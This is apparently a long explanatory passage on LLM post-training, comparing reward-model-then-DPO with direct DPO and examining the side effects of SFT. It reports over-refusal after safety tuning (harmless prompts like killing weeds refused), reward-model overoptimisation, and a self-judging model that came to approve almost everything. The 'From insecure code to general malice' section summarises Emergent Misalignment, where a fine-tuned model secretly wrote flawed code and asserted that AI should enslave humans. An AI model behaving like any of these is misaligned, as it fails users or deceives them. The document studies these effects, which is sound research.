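Swamy and colleagues compared the two routes using the Reddit summaries from the project by Stiennon and colleagues and open Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. From each SFT checkpoint, they trained a DPO policy and a reward model on the same 93,000 or so human comparisons. For two-stage training, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO with the top summary as the chosen answer and the bottom one as the rejected answer. Both routes used the same optimiser and settings, so only the training pairs differed. GPT-4o judged the resulting summaries on 600 test prompts.

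Starting from the SFT model, two-stage training had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than direct DPO, and the gap stayed about the same when both used only a fraction of the comparisons. Two-stage training also improved a policy already trained with direct DPO, even though the reward model had learned from the same pairs. Extra training steps don't explain this, because the researchers also ran direct DPO for twice as long. The result also doesn't depend on GPT-4o being the judge, since two-stage training did better on the mathematical objective that both methods are meant to optimise.

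### Rival explanations

Perhaps a policy learns more from its own answers than from answers written by others. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how the policy's own answers help. The labels for those answers come from a reward model trained on the old pairs, and in principle one could work out the best policy for that reward model without sampling anything. But this argument is only theoretical, because a dataset can contain information that training has trouble extracting, and the policy's own answers might make it easier to extract.

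DPO may also be worse at keeping the policy close to the reference model, because a fixed set of pairs covers only some of the answers the policy can give. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. But other researchers have added an explicit KL penalty to DPO without fully closing the gap. In the summarisation experiments, both routes also used the same form of regularisation.

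Alternatively, more pairs might make the optimisation easier, just as filling in extra squares makes a sudoku easier even if it already has only one solution. To test this, the researchers also generated and ranked summaries for the SFT prompts, which nearly tripled the training set. The win rate barely changed, though the benefit of extra pairs could have levelled off earlier.

Two-stage training might also have an advantage because reward models make better use of varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many policies, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower set in which the SFT model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o picked the winner. Two-stage training still improved the DPO policy, which counts against this explanation. But when it started from the SFT model, it now only roughly matched direct DPO. The researchers found this unsurprising, because the reward model was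 relabelling the same kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already labelled. The results also fit the idea that the advantage comes from on-policy answers, since it disappeared when direct DPO had on-policy pairs too and returned when the improved policy supplied fresh ones.

The remaining alternative explanation, which builds on work by Tajwar and colleagues from 2024, is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with two that used a policy's probabilities as scores, one with a reference model (as in DPO) and one without. The ordinary reward model was the best at predicting held-out comparisons between familiar kinds of answers, and the DPO version was the worst. The three ranked in the same order at picking the best of many new summaries. Better generalization to unfamiliar answers doesn't explain why the ordinary reward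 model was already ahead on familiar ones.

### A simple judge first

Checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap, and Swamy and colleagues suggest that many language tasks have one. In their maze example, a model that judges routes needs to know only that a good route reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while a model that finds routes from any position needs to know which way to turn at every point.

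A simple rule takes fewer examples to learn than a complicated one. This can hold even for a very large network, because neural networks tend to find simple functions that fit their data. On this account, two-stage training first finds a simple reward model and then finds the policy that is best for it. This rules out the many policies that fit the comparisons but aren't best for any simple reward model, while direct training has to choose among those too. The advantage comes from a built-in assumption that a fairly simple rule lies behind the labels, not from any new information about preferences.

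Swamy and colleagues state this as another equivalence. For a set $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ of simple reward models, $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ is the set of policies that are best for at least one of them. Two-stage training with $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ gives the same result as direct training restricted to $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$. The theorem again assumes that the networks can represent the exact solutions. The researchers know of no practical way to impose the restriction except by training a reward model first.

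If summaries really are simple to judge, a small network should judge them about as well as a large one. This was roughly true when reward models of different sizes picked the best of several summaries from the same policy. Reward models much smaller than the policy did almost as well as those of equal size, and much larger ones did no better. But the largest model was only about five times the size of the smallest, which is a fairly narrow range.

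### Making judging as hard as answering

The explanation also predicts that two-stage training loses its advantage when judging is no simpler than answering. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The first experiment made answering easier by asking for two-word summaries. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. Writing such a short answer takes very little planning, so the policy should be about as simple as a judge. In this setting, adding two-stage training to direct DPO raised the win rate by only about 1 point.

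They then made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words in a summary also appear, in the same order, in a human-written one. To predict this score, a judge has to have learned the human summary for each post, and a model that had learned those summaries could write them itself. Two-stage training brought no improvement. The policy still had room to improve, because another pass of direct DPO raised the score slightly.

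These two results are the best evidence for the explanation because it predicted both. But two-word summaries may leave little room for one answer to be much better than another. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have predicted the labels badly, which would make its rankings of little use whatever causes the usual gap.

The advantage may also depend on model size. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge computer programs and compared DPO on fixed pairs with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples new outputs during training. On picking the best of several programs, judges trained with GRPO led by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters but by only 6.65 at 14 billion. Swamy and colleagues' gap of 10 to 12 points could likewise be smaller in models much larger than theirs.

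### Does a policy judge badly because it has to learn to write?

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute one part of this account. A policy trained with DPO can score answers, but it often ranks them less accurately than an ordinary reward model. A natural explanation is that the policy has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

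Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while its total probability of giving a correct answer rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of a correct answer would rise to at most about one in 45 million.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but can be very hard to find. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. When used as a judge, the model identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but it generated no correct routes itself.

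Razin and colleagues blame the policy's sensitivity to wording instead. Making one answer more probable may barely raise the probability of a paraphrase made of different tokens, and can even lower it. An ordinary reward model scores the network's internal representation of the answer, which can be similar for two paraphrases. In tests on six models, ordinary reward models did better than policies used as judges on paraphrased and translated answers, but the policies did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

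If this is right, some of the success of two-stage training may come from how reward models compute their scores. That success would then be weaker evidence that judging is simpler than answering. Developers would still have a reason to use two-stage training, since the reward model would still rank answers better.

### Recognising facts before recalling them

A more direct test is to measure both skills in the same model as it learns. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They then asked the models either to supply an answer or to say whether a proposed one was right. The models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could supply it, and the gap usually closed with more training. During further training on unrelated facts, the models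 lost the ability to supply answers much faster than the ability to recognise them.

The researchers also changed the answers to some facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the new and the old answer as correct. Nothing in the training data marked the old answer as wrong, which is the kind of information negative examples are supposed to provide.

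Davidson and colleagues distinguish this factual gap from the gaps in computation, where checking a solution can be easier than finding it, and in aesthetic judgement, where nobody can measure correctness objectively. Preferences between summaries depend on taste as well as fact, so a model that recognises the name of a cure before it can recall it won't necessarily recognise a good summary before it can write one.

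### From preference training to SFT

Swamy and colleagues compare two kinds of preference training that start from the same SFT model and learn from the same comparisons. They don't test training on more demonstrations instead, so their result supports the case against SFT only by analogy. SFT, like direct DPO, fits the policy to the data without first learning a judge. Swamy and colleagues say that similar arguments apply to SFT, and they cite work in which learning a reward from demonstrations beat plain imitation.

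A theorem restated in *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) comes closer by comparing a policy that imitates $n$ expert demonstrations with a verifier fitted to the rewards in the same data. When experts solve problems in varied ways, the imitator's shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than $\sigma_e\sqrt{1/n}$, where $\sigma_e$ measures the variety. The verifier's error shrinks roughly like $H/n$, where $H$ is the length of a solution. With 100 times as much data, the first bound falls by a factor of 10 and the second by about 100. But fitting the verifier requires a reward for each solution, which ordinary SFT data don't include. Long solutions also weaken the verifier's guarantee, so the theorem shows an advantage for it only when there are enough data.

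In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with learning from a judge. They started with Command R7B, a small model from Cohere. In one run they fine-tuned it on answers written by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion parameters. In the other they used reinforcement learning, with the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. DeepSeek-R1 had turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer has exactly three bullet points. The reward was the share of questions the judge answered with yes.

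| Test | Before | SFT on the 120B model's answers | Reinforcement learning with the 20B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 73.89 | 81.93 | 84.20 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 87.60 | 83.60 | 89.60 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 35.67 | 31.83 | 39.33 |

The policy learned more about following instructions from a smaller model's judgments than from a larger model's answers. The reinforcement learning prompts contained no mathematics, so the policy's improvement in mathematics is a side effect, as is its decline in mathematics after SFT.

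However, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of judging. Reinforcement learning also used DeepSeek-R1's checklists. When the 20B model instead judged each answer as a whole, the IFEval score was 80.80, slightly below the SFT result. Reinforcement learning also used the policy's own answers, whereas SFT used another model's, so on-policy data may account for some of the difference. SFT on the policy's own answers that the verifier rated highest would have been a useful control. Dash and colleagues also don't report giving the two runs equal computation, and they tested only one base model on instructions that a program can check.

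Other runs in *Soft-SVeRL* show that the results depend heavily on the verifier. When the initial policy served as the verifier, reinforcement learning left the IFEval score almost unchanged at 73.83. When the researchers trained one model as both writer and judge without safeguards, it came to approve almost everything, and the score fell to 55.1. With safeguards, including some examples with known correct verdicts, the score reached 77.02. If this model was better at judging than at writing, the difference was too small for it to teach itself much.

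### Writing what they cannot assess

Like *Soft-SVeRL*, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) found models that judge poorly. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. Each task had two versions, one that involved writing an answer and one that involved choosing the correct answer from a list. On 10 of the datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing the correct one.

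Wrong answers that were nearly right caused the most trouble. On a summarisation dataset, GPT-4 chose the right summary every time when the wrong ones were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People remained accurate with both kinds.

This result compares models with people, and a model can be worse than people at choosing but still be better at choosing than at writing. The models were also general assistants from 2023, not reward models trained on comparisons. But the difficulty with near-misses matters for reward models too, because as a policy improves, the reward model has to rank bad answers that are harder to tell from good ones.

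### Optimising hard against a learned judge

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail when a policy searches for answers that the reward model overrates. Human labelling errors make this problem worse, but it occurs even when the labels are perfect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treating its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. As they optimised answers against a smaller model, the 6-billion-parameter model's score rose at first and then fell.

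They measured how far optimisation had gone by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the true score $R$, one for reinforcement learning and one for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. In the first formula, the true score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.25, the peak would come at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At a divergence of 16, the gain would be gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then held for up to 60,000.

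Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. So even if a judge is simpler to learn than a policy, learning it still takes a fair amount of data. A KL penalty didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the starting policy, and its effect was much like stopping training early.

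Training directly on the pairs doesn't avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Over-optimisation is therefore a weakness of both ways of learning from limited comparisons, so it isn't a reason to prefer direct training.

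Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons $M$ and the permitted KL divergence $K$. It grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

So a developer should let the policy move further from the reference model only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows. Once the amount of data is the limit, adding comparisons raises the achievable gain slowly. Going from 1,000 to a million doubles $\log M$ and raises the gain by about 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them.

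The theory behind the formula assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other answer's, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Swamy and colleagues' explanation assumes the opposite, that a simple rule learned from some answers applies to others. Real reward models do generalise somewhat to new answers, but the gains in Aouad and colleagues' experiments still grew about as slowly as their theory predicts.

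## Why is it risky to correct a model by adding more demonstrations?

Adding a hundred kind replies about teddy bears to the SFT data could change how the model answers other prompts, even if the replies took no effort to write. This was the Amidis' point about balance. Experiments since 2023 have found several such side effects, including needless refusals and false statements. It is less clear that comparisons avoid these side effects.

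### How proportions become habits

The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each kind of answer as often as the data do. Suppose a demonstration set contains $n$ prompts that the model cannot tell apart, and $k$ of the demonstrations are refusals. If the model refuses such prompts with probability $p$, the part of the loss that concerns the choice between refusing and helping is

$$L(p) = -k \log p - (n-k)\log(1-p)$$

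Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = k/n$, so with enough training the model refuses at the rate found in the data.

In an invented example, a training set includes 200 borderline prompts about things like locks, medicines and weedkiller. In 20 of them (10%), the user means harm and the demonstration refuses. The developer later finds that the model has helped with some harmful requests, and adds 80 demonstrations that refuse harmful prompts much like the first 200. Refusals now make up 100 of these 280 demonstrations, or 36%.

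The model would refuse those 100 requests and answer the other 180 if it could recognise which were harmful, but otherwise it will refuse all of them at the same rate, about 36%. It would then refuse about 64 of the 180 harmless prompts, up from 18, and still help with 64% of the harmful ones. Bringing the refusal rate back to 10% would take 720 more helpful demonstrations, nine for each refusal added, and would undo the correction. Adding prompts that look alike but need different answers would be better, because the model would learn what separates them.

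The 36% figure applies if the model samples from its full range of probabilities. If it instead always gave the likelier kind of answer, it would refuse none of these prompts at 36%, but all of them once another 81 refusals pushed the share past half. A correction can therefore seem to have no side effects until a slightly larger one abruptly changes the model's behaviour.

Real models can partly tell such prompts apart. But a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change made for one prompt carries over to others, especially those it represents similarly. Developers can't easily predict which prompts those will be.

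### Refusing to kill weeds

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment close to the invented one. The researchers took 20,000 general demonstrations from Alpaca, a public collection, and added between 100 and 2,000 safety demonstrations. The safety prompts came from people who had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, and GPT-3.5 wrote the replies, most of them refusals. The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Falcon model on each mixture.

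Without safety data, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety demonstrations made its replies much less harmful and barely changed its scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The damage appeared on 50 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, such as "How can I kill weeds?" When the training set included 2,000 safety demonstrations, the model gave needlessly cautious replies to more than half of these prompts. Safety demonstrations made up only 9% of that set, but their share among prompts with similar wording seems to have mattered more, because almost none of those examples showed the model helping. Bianchi and colleagues suspect the same cause, since their set contained few harmless prompts that looked harmful. Fifty prompts are too few for a precise rate,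 but a rise from a few refusals to more than half is too large to attribute to chance.

The safety demonstrations also failed to carry over fully from questions to instructions. A model trained on safety prompts phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") learned less about refusing instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") than one trained on safety prompts phrased as instructions.

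### Mixing skills

Demonstrations of one skill can also interfere with another. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models on solutions to school mathematics problems, programming tasks and general conversations with ChatGPT. They trained on each dataset alone, on all three mixed, and on one after another. The mathematics and code scores below are percentages of problems solved, and the chat score is GPT-4's mark out of ten.

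| Training | 7B: maths | 7B: code | 7B: chat | 33B: maths | 33B: code | 33B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each skill | 49.1 | 18.4 | 5.88 | 57.9 | 26.8 | 6.63 |
| All three mixed | 47.5 | 14.6 | 5.76 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 6.07 |
| Code, then maths, then chat | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.72 | 47.3 | 24.8 | 6.73 |
| Code and maths, then chat with a little of both | 41.9 | 17.7 | 6.08 | 56.4 | 25.0 | 6.73 |

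Mixing lowered every score in these two models, though some of the differences are small. The coding test has only 164 problems, so the 7-billion-parameter model's decline is six problems. A 13-billion-parameter model did better at code after mixed training. Training in sequence had a much larger effect. The smaller model lost over a third of its mathematical score when it was trained on chat last, and recovered more than half of that loss when Dong and colleagues kept 1/256 of the specialised data in the final stage.

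The effect reversed with small amounts of data. When the researchers used 1/256 of each collection, training on one skill mostly improved the others, and larger models gained more. The other collections started to act as noise only when data was plentiful.

Dong and colleagues conclude that the amount of data matters more than the ratio, which seems to count against the Amidis' emphasis on proportions. They held one collection fixed while varying the size of the others, and found little change in mathematics or chat. This design changes the amount and the ratio together, so it can't fully separate them. Coding was the exception. Its scores fluctuated with the ratio, and the chat collection contained code in a different style, which fits the refusal example well. Removing code and mathematics from the chat data cut it from 86,000 to 63,000 examples and reduced the conflicts. Proportions seem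 to matter most among demonstrations that resemble each other, so a developer can probably add translation examples without much effect on arithmetic.

### Teaching facts the model doesn't know

The UMass Amherst slides warned of hallucinations, which may arise because a demonstration containing a fact the model hasn't learned trains it to state facts it hasn't learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

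To find out what the model knew, the researchers wrote ten prompts for each question, each with different worked examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the fine-tuned models on other questions.

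The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. While it had learned few of them, they did almost no harm. But as it learned the rest, its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple formula described the relationship well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,f_{\text{known}} - 8.3\,f_{\text{unknown}}$$

Each $f$ is the fraction of the whole training set that consists of facts of that kind the model has learned. If half the set consists of unknown facts, learning them all should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a training set fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes through the data.

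Training only on unknown facts did far more damage. On questions the original model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after long training. The harm also spread to types of questions that weren't in the training data. For example, learning the locations of obscure places could make the model worse at naming founders.

Gekhman and colleagues found that a developer could largely avoid this by stopping training early or removing the unknown facts. When they instead replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and its accuracy no longer fell with long training. It therefore answered about 36% of all the questions correctly, down from 43%, but gave wrong answers to only 22%, down from 57%, which would be a good trade for many uses.

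The experiment used one model and very short answers, and it counted wrong answers as hallucinations. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) says that most earlier studies mixed different types of knowledge in training, which makes it hard to tell which type causes the harm. It also describes a finding by Sun and colleagues that newly learned names became more probable even in contexts where they did not belong. This resembles the refusal example, except that names rather than refusals spread to the wrong questions.

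### From insecure code to general malice

In these cases the harm spread between prompts that had something in common. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found that it can also spread to unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 demonstrations in which a user asks for help with some code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also started to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a small set of selected questions were misaligned, whereas the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

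In two control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant would secretly add a flaw to a user's program.

Later work supports this reading. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) with other narrow data, including bad medical advice, and in models as small as half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns of activity in affected models that were linked to a malicious character. The strongest pattern also predicted whether a model would misbehave. Fine-tuning an affected model on a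 few hundred harmless examples could restore its good behaviour.

Nobody would add such demonstrations as a correction. But a contractor who writes dismissive answers to questions about teddy bears may also be teaching the model a dismissive character, which might then show up in conversations about other topics. Checking that the demonstrations are balanced across topics wouldn't reveal this.

### A thousand careful examples

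If demonstrations have such wide effects, a small set of good ones should change a model a lot. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training. They picked 750 from question-and-answer sites and other online communities, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts were varied, but the answers kept to the style of a helpful assistant.

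Crowd workers then compared answers from LIMA and other models to 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Claude's 46% of the time, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 Alpaca demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style to use.

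The result shows that a developer can get a good assistant from SFT alone if the data are good. It is weaker evidence about preference training, because DaVinci003 and LIMA came from different base models. A fairer test would have compared LIMA with and without added preference training.

Later experiments support part of the proposal. Dong and colleagues found that chat quality rose quickly up to about 1,500 conversations and then slowly, while mathematics kept improving with more data. Gekhman and colleagues agree that most factual knowledge comes from pretraining, but argue that fine-tuning changes more than style. When they trained a model only on facts it always got right, it answered 40.5% of the test questions correctly. When they used the same format but trained it on facts it got right some of the time, it answered 43.6% correctly.

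LIMA also shows how much a few demonstrations can matter. Adding 30 multi-turn conversations to its training set greatly improved its ability to hold such conversations. Only 13 of its 1,000 demonstrations dealt with harmful or offensive requests, and it replied safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Adding refusals could raise that figure, but each one would carry more weight than in a larger set. The 80 refusals in the invented example would make up over 7% of the enlarged set.

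### Comparisons have proportions too

Clawdemy's claim that preference tuning avoids the problem of balance can't be right in general, because somebody has to choose the prompts for the comparisons, and what the model learns from those comparisons also carries over to similar prompts.

Suppose the developer in the invented example collects 100 preference pairs on borderline prompts, each with one refusal and one helpful answer. Labellers prefer the refusal in the 80 harmful cases and the helpful answer in the 20 harmless ones. If the model can't tell the prompts apart, the best-fitting gap between the scores is $\log(80/20)$, or about 1.39. Under DPO, the odds of refusing then rise by a factor of

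$$e^{1.39/\beta} = 4^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$, a model that refused 10% of the time would refuse 31% of the time, close to the 36% that SFT produced. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of refusal rise by a factor of about a million, and the model refuses almost everything. A developer would normally stop training long before that. Still, SFT on unbalanced data settles at the proportion in the data, while preference optimisation can go well beyond it.

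Preference training has side effects too. InstructGPT's scores fell on public tests, and human labels can encourage sycophancy. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that their findings may extend to DPO, since the chosen answers can also contain facts new to the model, but they didn't test this. Wang and colleagues also produced broad misbehaviour with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for bad answers in a narrow area.

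Comparisons are limited when the model writes both answers. If the model refuses 10% of the time, only 18% of pairs sampled for the same prompt will contain exactly one refusal. The other pairs compare two helpful answers or two refusals, so they do little to change how often the model refuses. Pairs written by someone else don't have this limit, which suggests that the source of the answers matters more than whether anyone compares them.

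### Learning from the model's own answers

Work from 2025 on forgetting, the loss of old skills while a model learns a new one, tests that idea better. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, using either SFT or reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. They repeated each method with dozens of settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on six unrelated tests hardly changed after reinforcement learning, but gains on the new task after SFT came with substantial losses elsewhere, especially in mathematics.

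Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar result in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for SFT. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative loss means the other skills improved slightly.

| Model and new skill | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
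|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A lower learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT, but the model then learned less of the new skill. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Command R7B lost some of its mathematical ability under SFT, which fits the same pattern. These are harsh tests of SFT because each run used demonstrations of a single skill. A developer preparing a general assistant would mix in demonstrations of other skills, and Dong and colleagues' results suggest that even a small amount would help.

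Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model from where it started. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers the other half. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers, so the model can keep their proportions and end at 80% A and 20% B. The KL divergence from the original model is then $\log 2$, or 0.69. If every demonstration uses B, SFT pushes the model towards 100% B, where the divergence is $\log 10$, or 2.30. Both models always answer correctly, but SFT has also trained the model to avoid A, which the task didn't require.

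In a small image-classification experiment, this distance on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method the researchers used. In the language models, it explained 71%. For the image task, the researchers also worked out which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So SFT doesn't necessarily do damage if the demonstrations stay close to what the model would have produced.

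Chen and colleagues agree that the model's own answers are the main cause, but in their experiments the link between distance and forgetting didn't always hold. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. They also found that SFT on the model's own correct answers still led to severe forgetting when they collected the answers once, before training. When they collected new ones at the start of each pass through the data, the model forgot little or nothing and learned the new skill about as well as with the larger model's answers, or better.

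Shenfeld and colleagues' account doesn't easily explain why training on answers collected once failed, because correct answers sampled from the original model represent, on average, the smallest possible change to it. Perhaps the model overfitted to those samples when it saw them again. Whatever the reason, starting with on-policy answers may also not be enough for DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

Both projects used an automatic check to mark each answer right or wrong, rather than human preferences. But Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the science questions in four ways, which let them separate the effect of bad examples from the effect of the model's own answers.

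| Method | Answers from | Uses wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model itself | No | Low |
| SFT | Outside | No | High |
| SimPO | Outside | Yes | High |

SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Here it trained the model on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and the incorrect ones came from another model. Its trade-off between learning and forgetting resembled that of SFT. Reinforce used no signal from wrong answers and did about as well as GRPO.

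This result comes from one task and one small model, but it is the most direct evidence on the Amidis' claim, and it suggests that sampling from the model matters more than comparing answers. A developer who trains on preference pairs written by other models should expect much the same side effects as from demonstrations. Sampling from the model throughout training and using only its good answers can avoid much of the forgetting.

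## What does a rejected answer teach that a demonstration does not?

If training on a model's own good answers already avoids most of the side effects, rejected answers need some other justification. The Amidis use them to supply a negative signal. Contrary to what people sometimes say, SFT also makes some answers less likely, since probabilities add up to one, but it does so without regard to which answers are bad.

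### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a model has only three possible answers to the teddy bear prompt: a good one (A) with a probability of 0.5, an acceptable one (B) with 0.3, and a bad one (C) with 0.2. Each answer has a logit $z$, a score that the model converts into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Real models do this for each token, but treating whole answers as the options keeps the arithmetic short. Training moves the logits along the gradient. For the log-probability of an answer $k$, the gradient is

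$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_i & \text{if } i = k \\ -p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table shows three possible updates. SFT on the good answer is a step of size one up the gradient of $\log p(A)$, and a purely negative signal is a step of the same size down the gradient of $\log p(C)$. The last row combines the two steps at half size, so that A's logit rises by 0.5 in every row.

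| Update | Change in the logits of A, B and C | New probabilities of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Raise $\log p(A)$ | +0.5, −0.3, −0.2 | 0.68, 0.18, 0.14 |
| Lower $\log p(C)$ | +0.5, +0.3, −0.8 | 0.62, 0.31, 0.07 |
| Raise $\log p(A) - \log p(C)$, half a step | +0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.10 |

SFT lowers the probability of the bad answer, C, from 0.20 to 0.14. But it lowers the probability of the acceptable answer, B, by more, so C goes from two-thirds as likely as B to nearly three-quarters as likely. SFT pushes down these two answers' logits in proportion to each answer's probability, regardless of how bad the answer is.

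SFT can even make a bad answer more common. If the acceptable answer, B, starts at a probability of 0.8, and A and the bad answer, C, start at 0.1 each, the same step on A gives 0.35 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.13 for C. The step pushes down almost entirely on B, and C gains some of the probability that B loses.

Five SFT steps on A would change the original probabilities to about 0.89, 0.06 and 0.05. With enough training, SFT nearly eliminates both the bad answer and the acceptable one. That does no harm if the question has one right answer, but for a request like the story about a dog and her pet grasshopper, it makes good stories unlikely along with bad ones.

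Directly lowering C's probability cuts it to about a third of its starting value and makes B slightly more likely. This update contains no information about whether A is better than B. A gains more than B only because it was already more likely. If the most likely answer had been another bad one, it would have gained the most, which is one way that pushing an answer down can make a model worse.

The paired update doesn't change B's logit, since the labeller never saw B and the loss doesn't include it. B's probability still falls to 0.24, because A gains more probability than C loses.

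Reinforcement learning with a reward model can take all three into account. If the answers' scores are $r_i$ and the policy's average score is $\bar r$, the average update to each logit, before any KL penalty, is proportional to

$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

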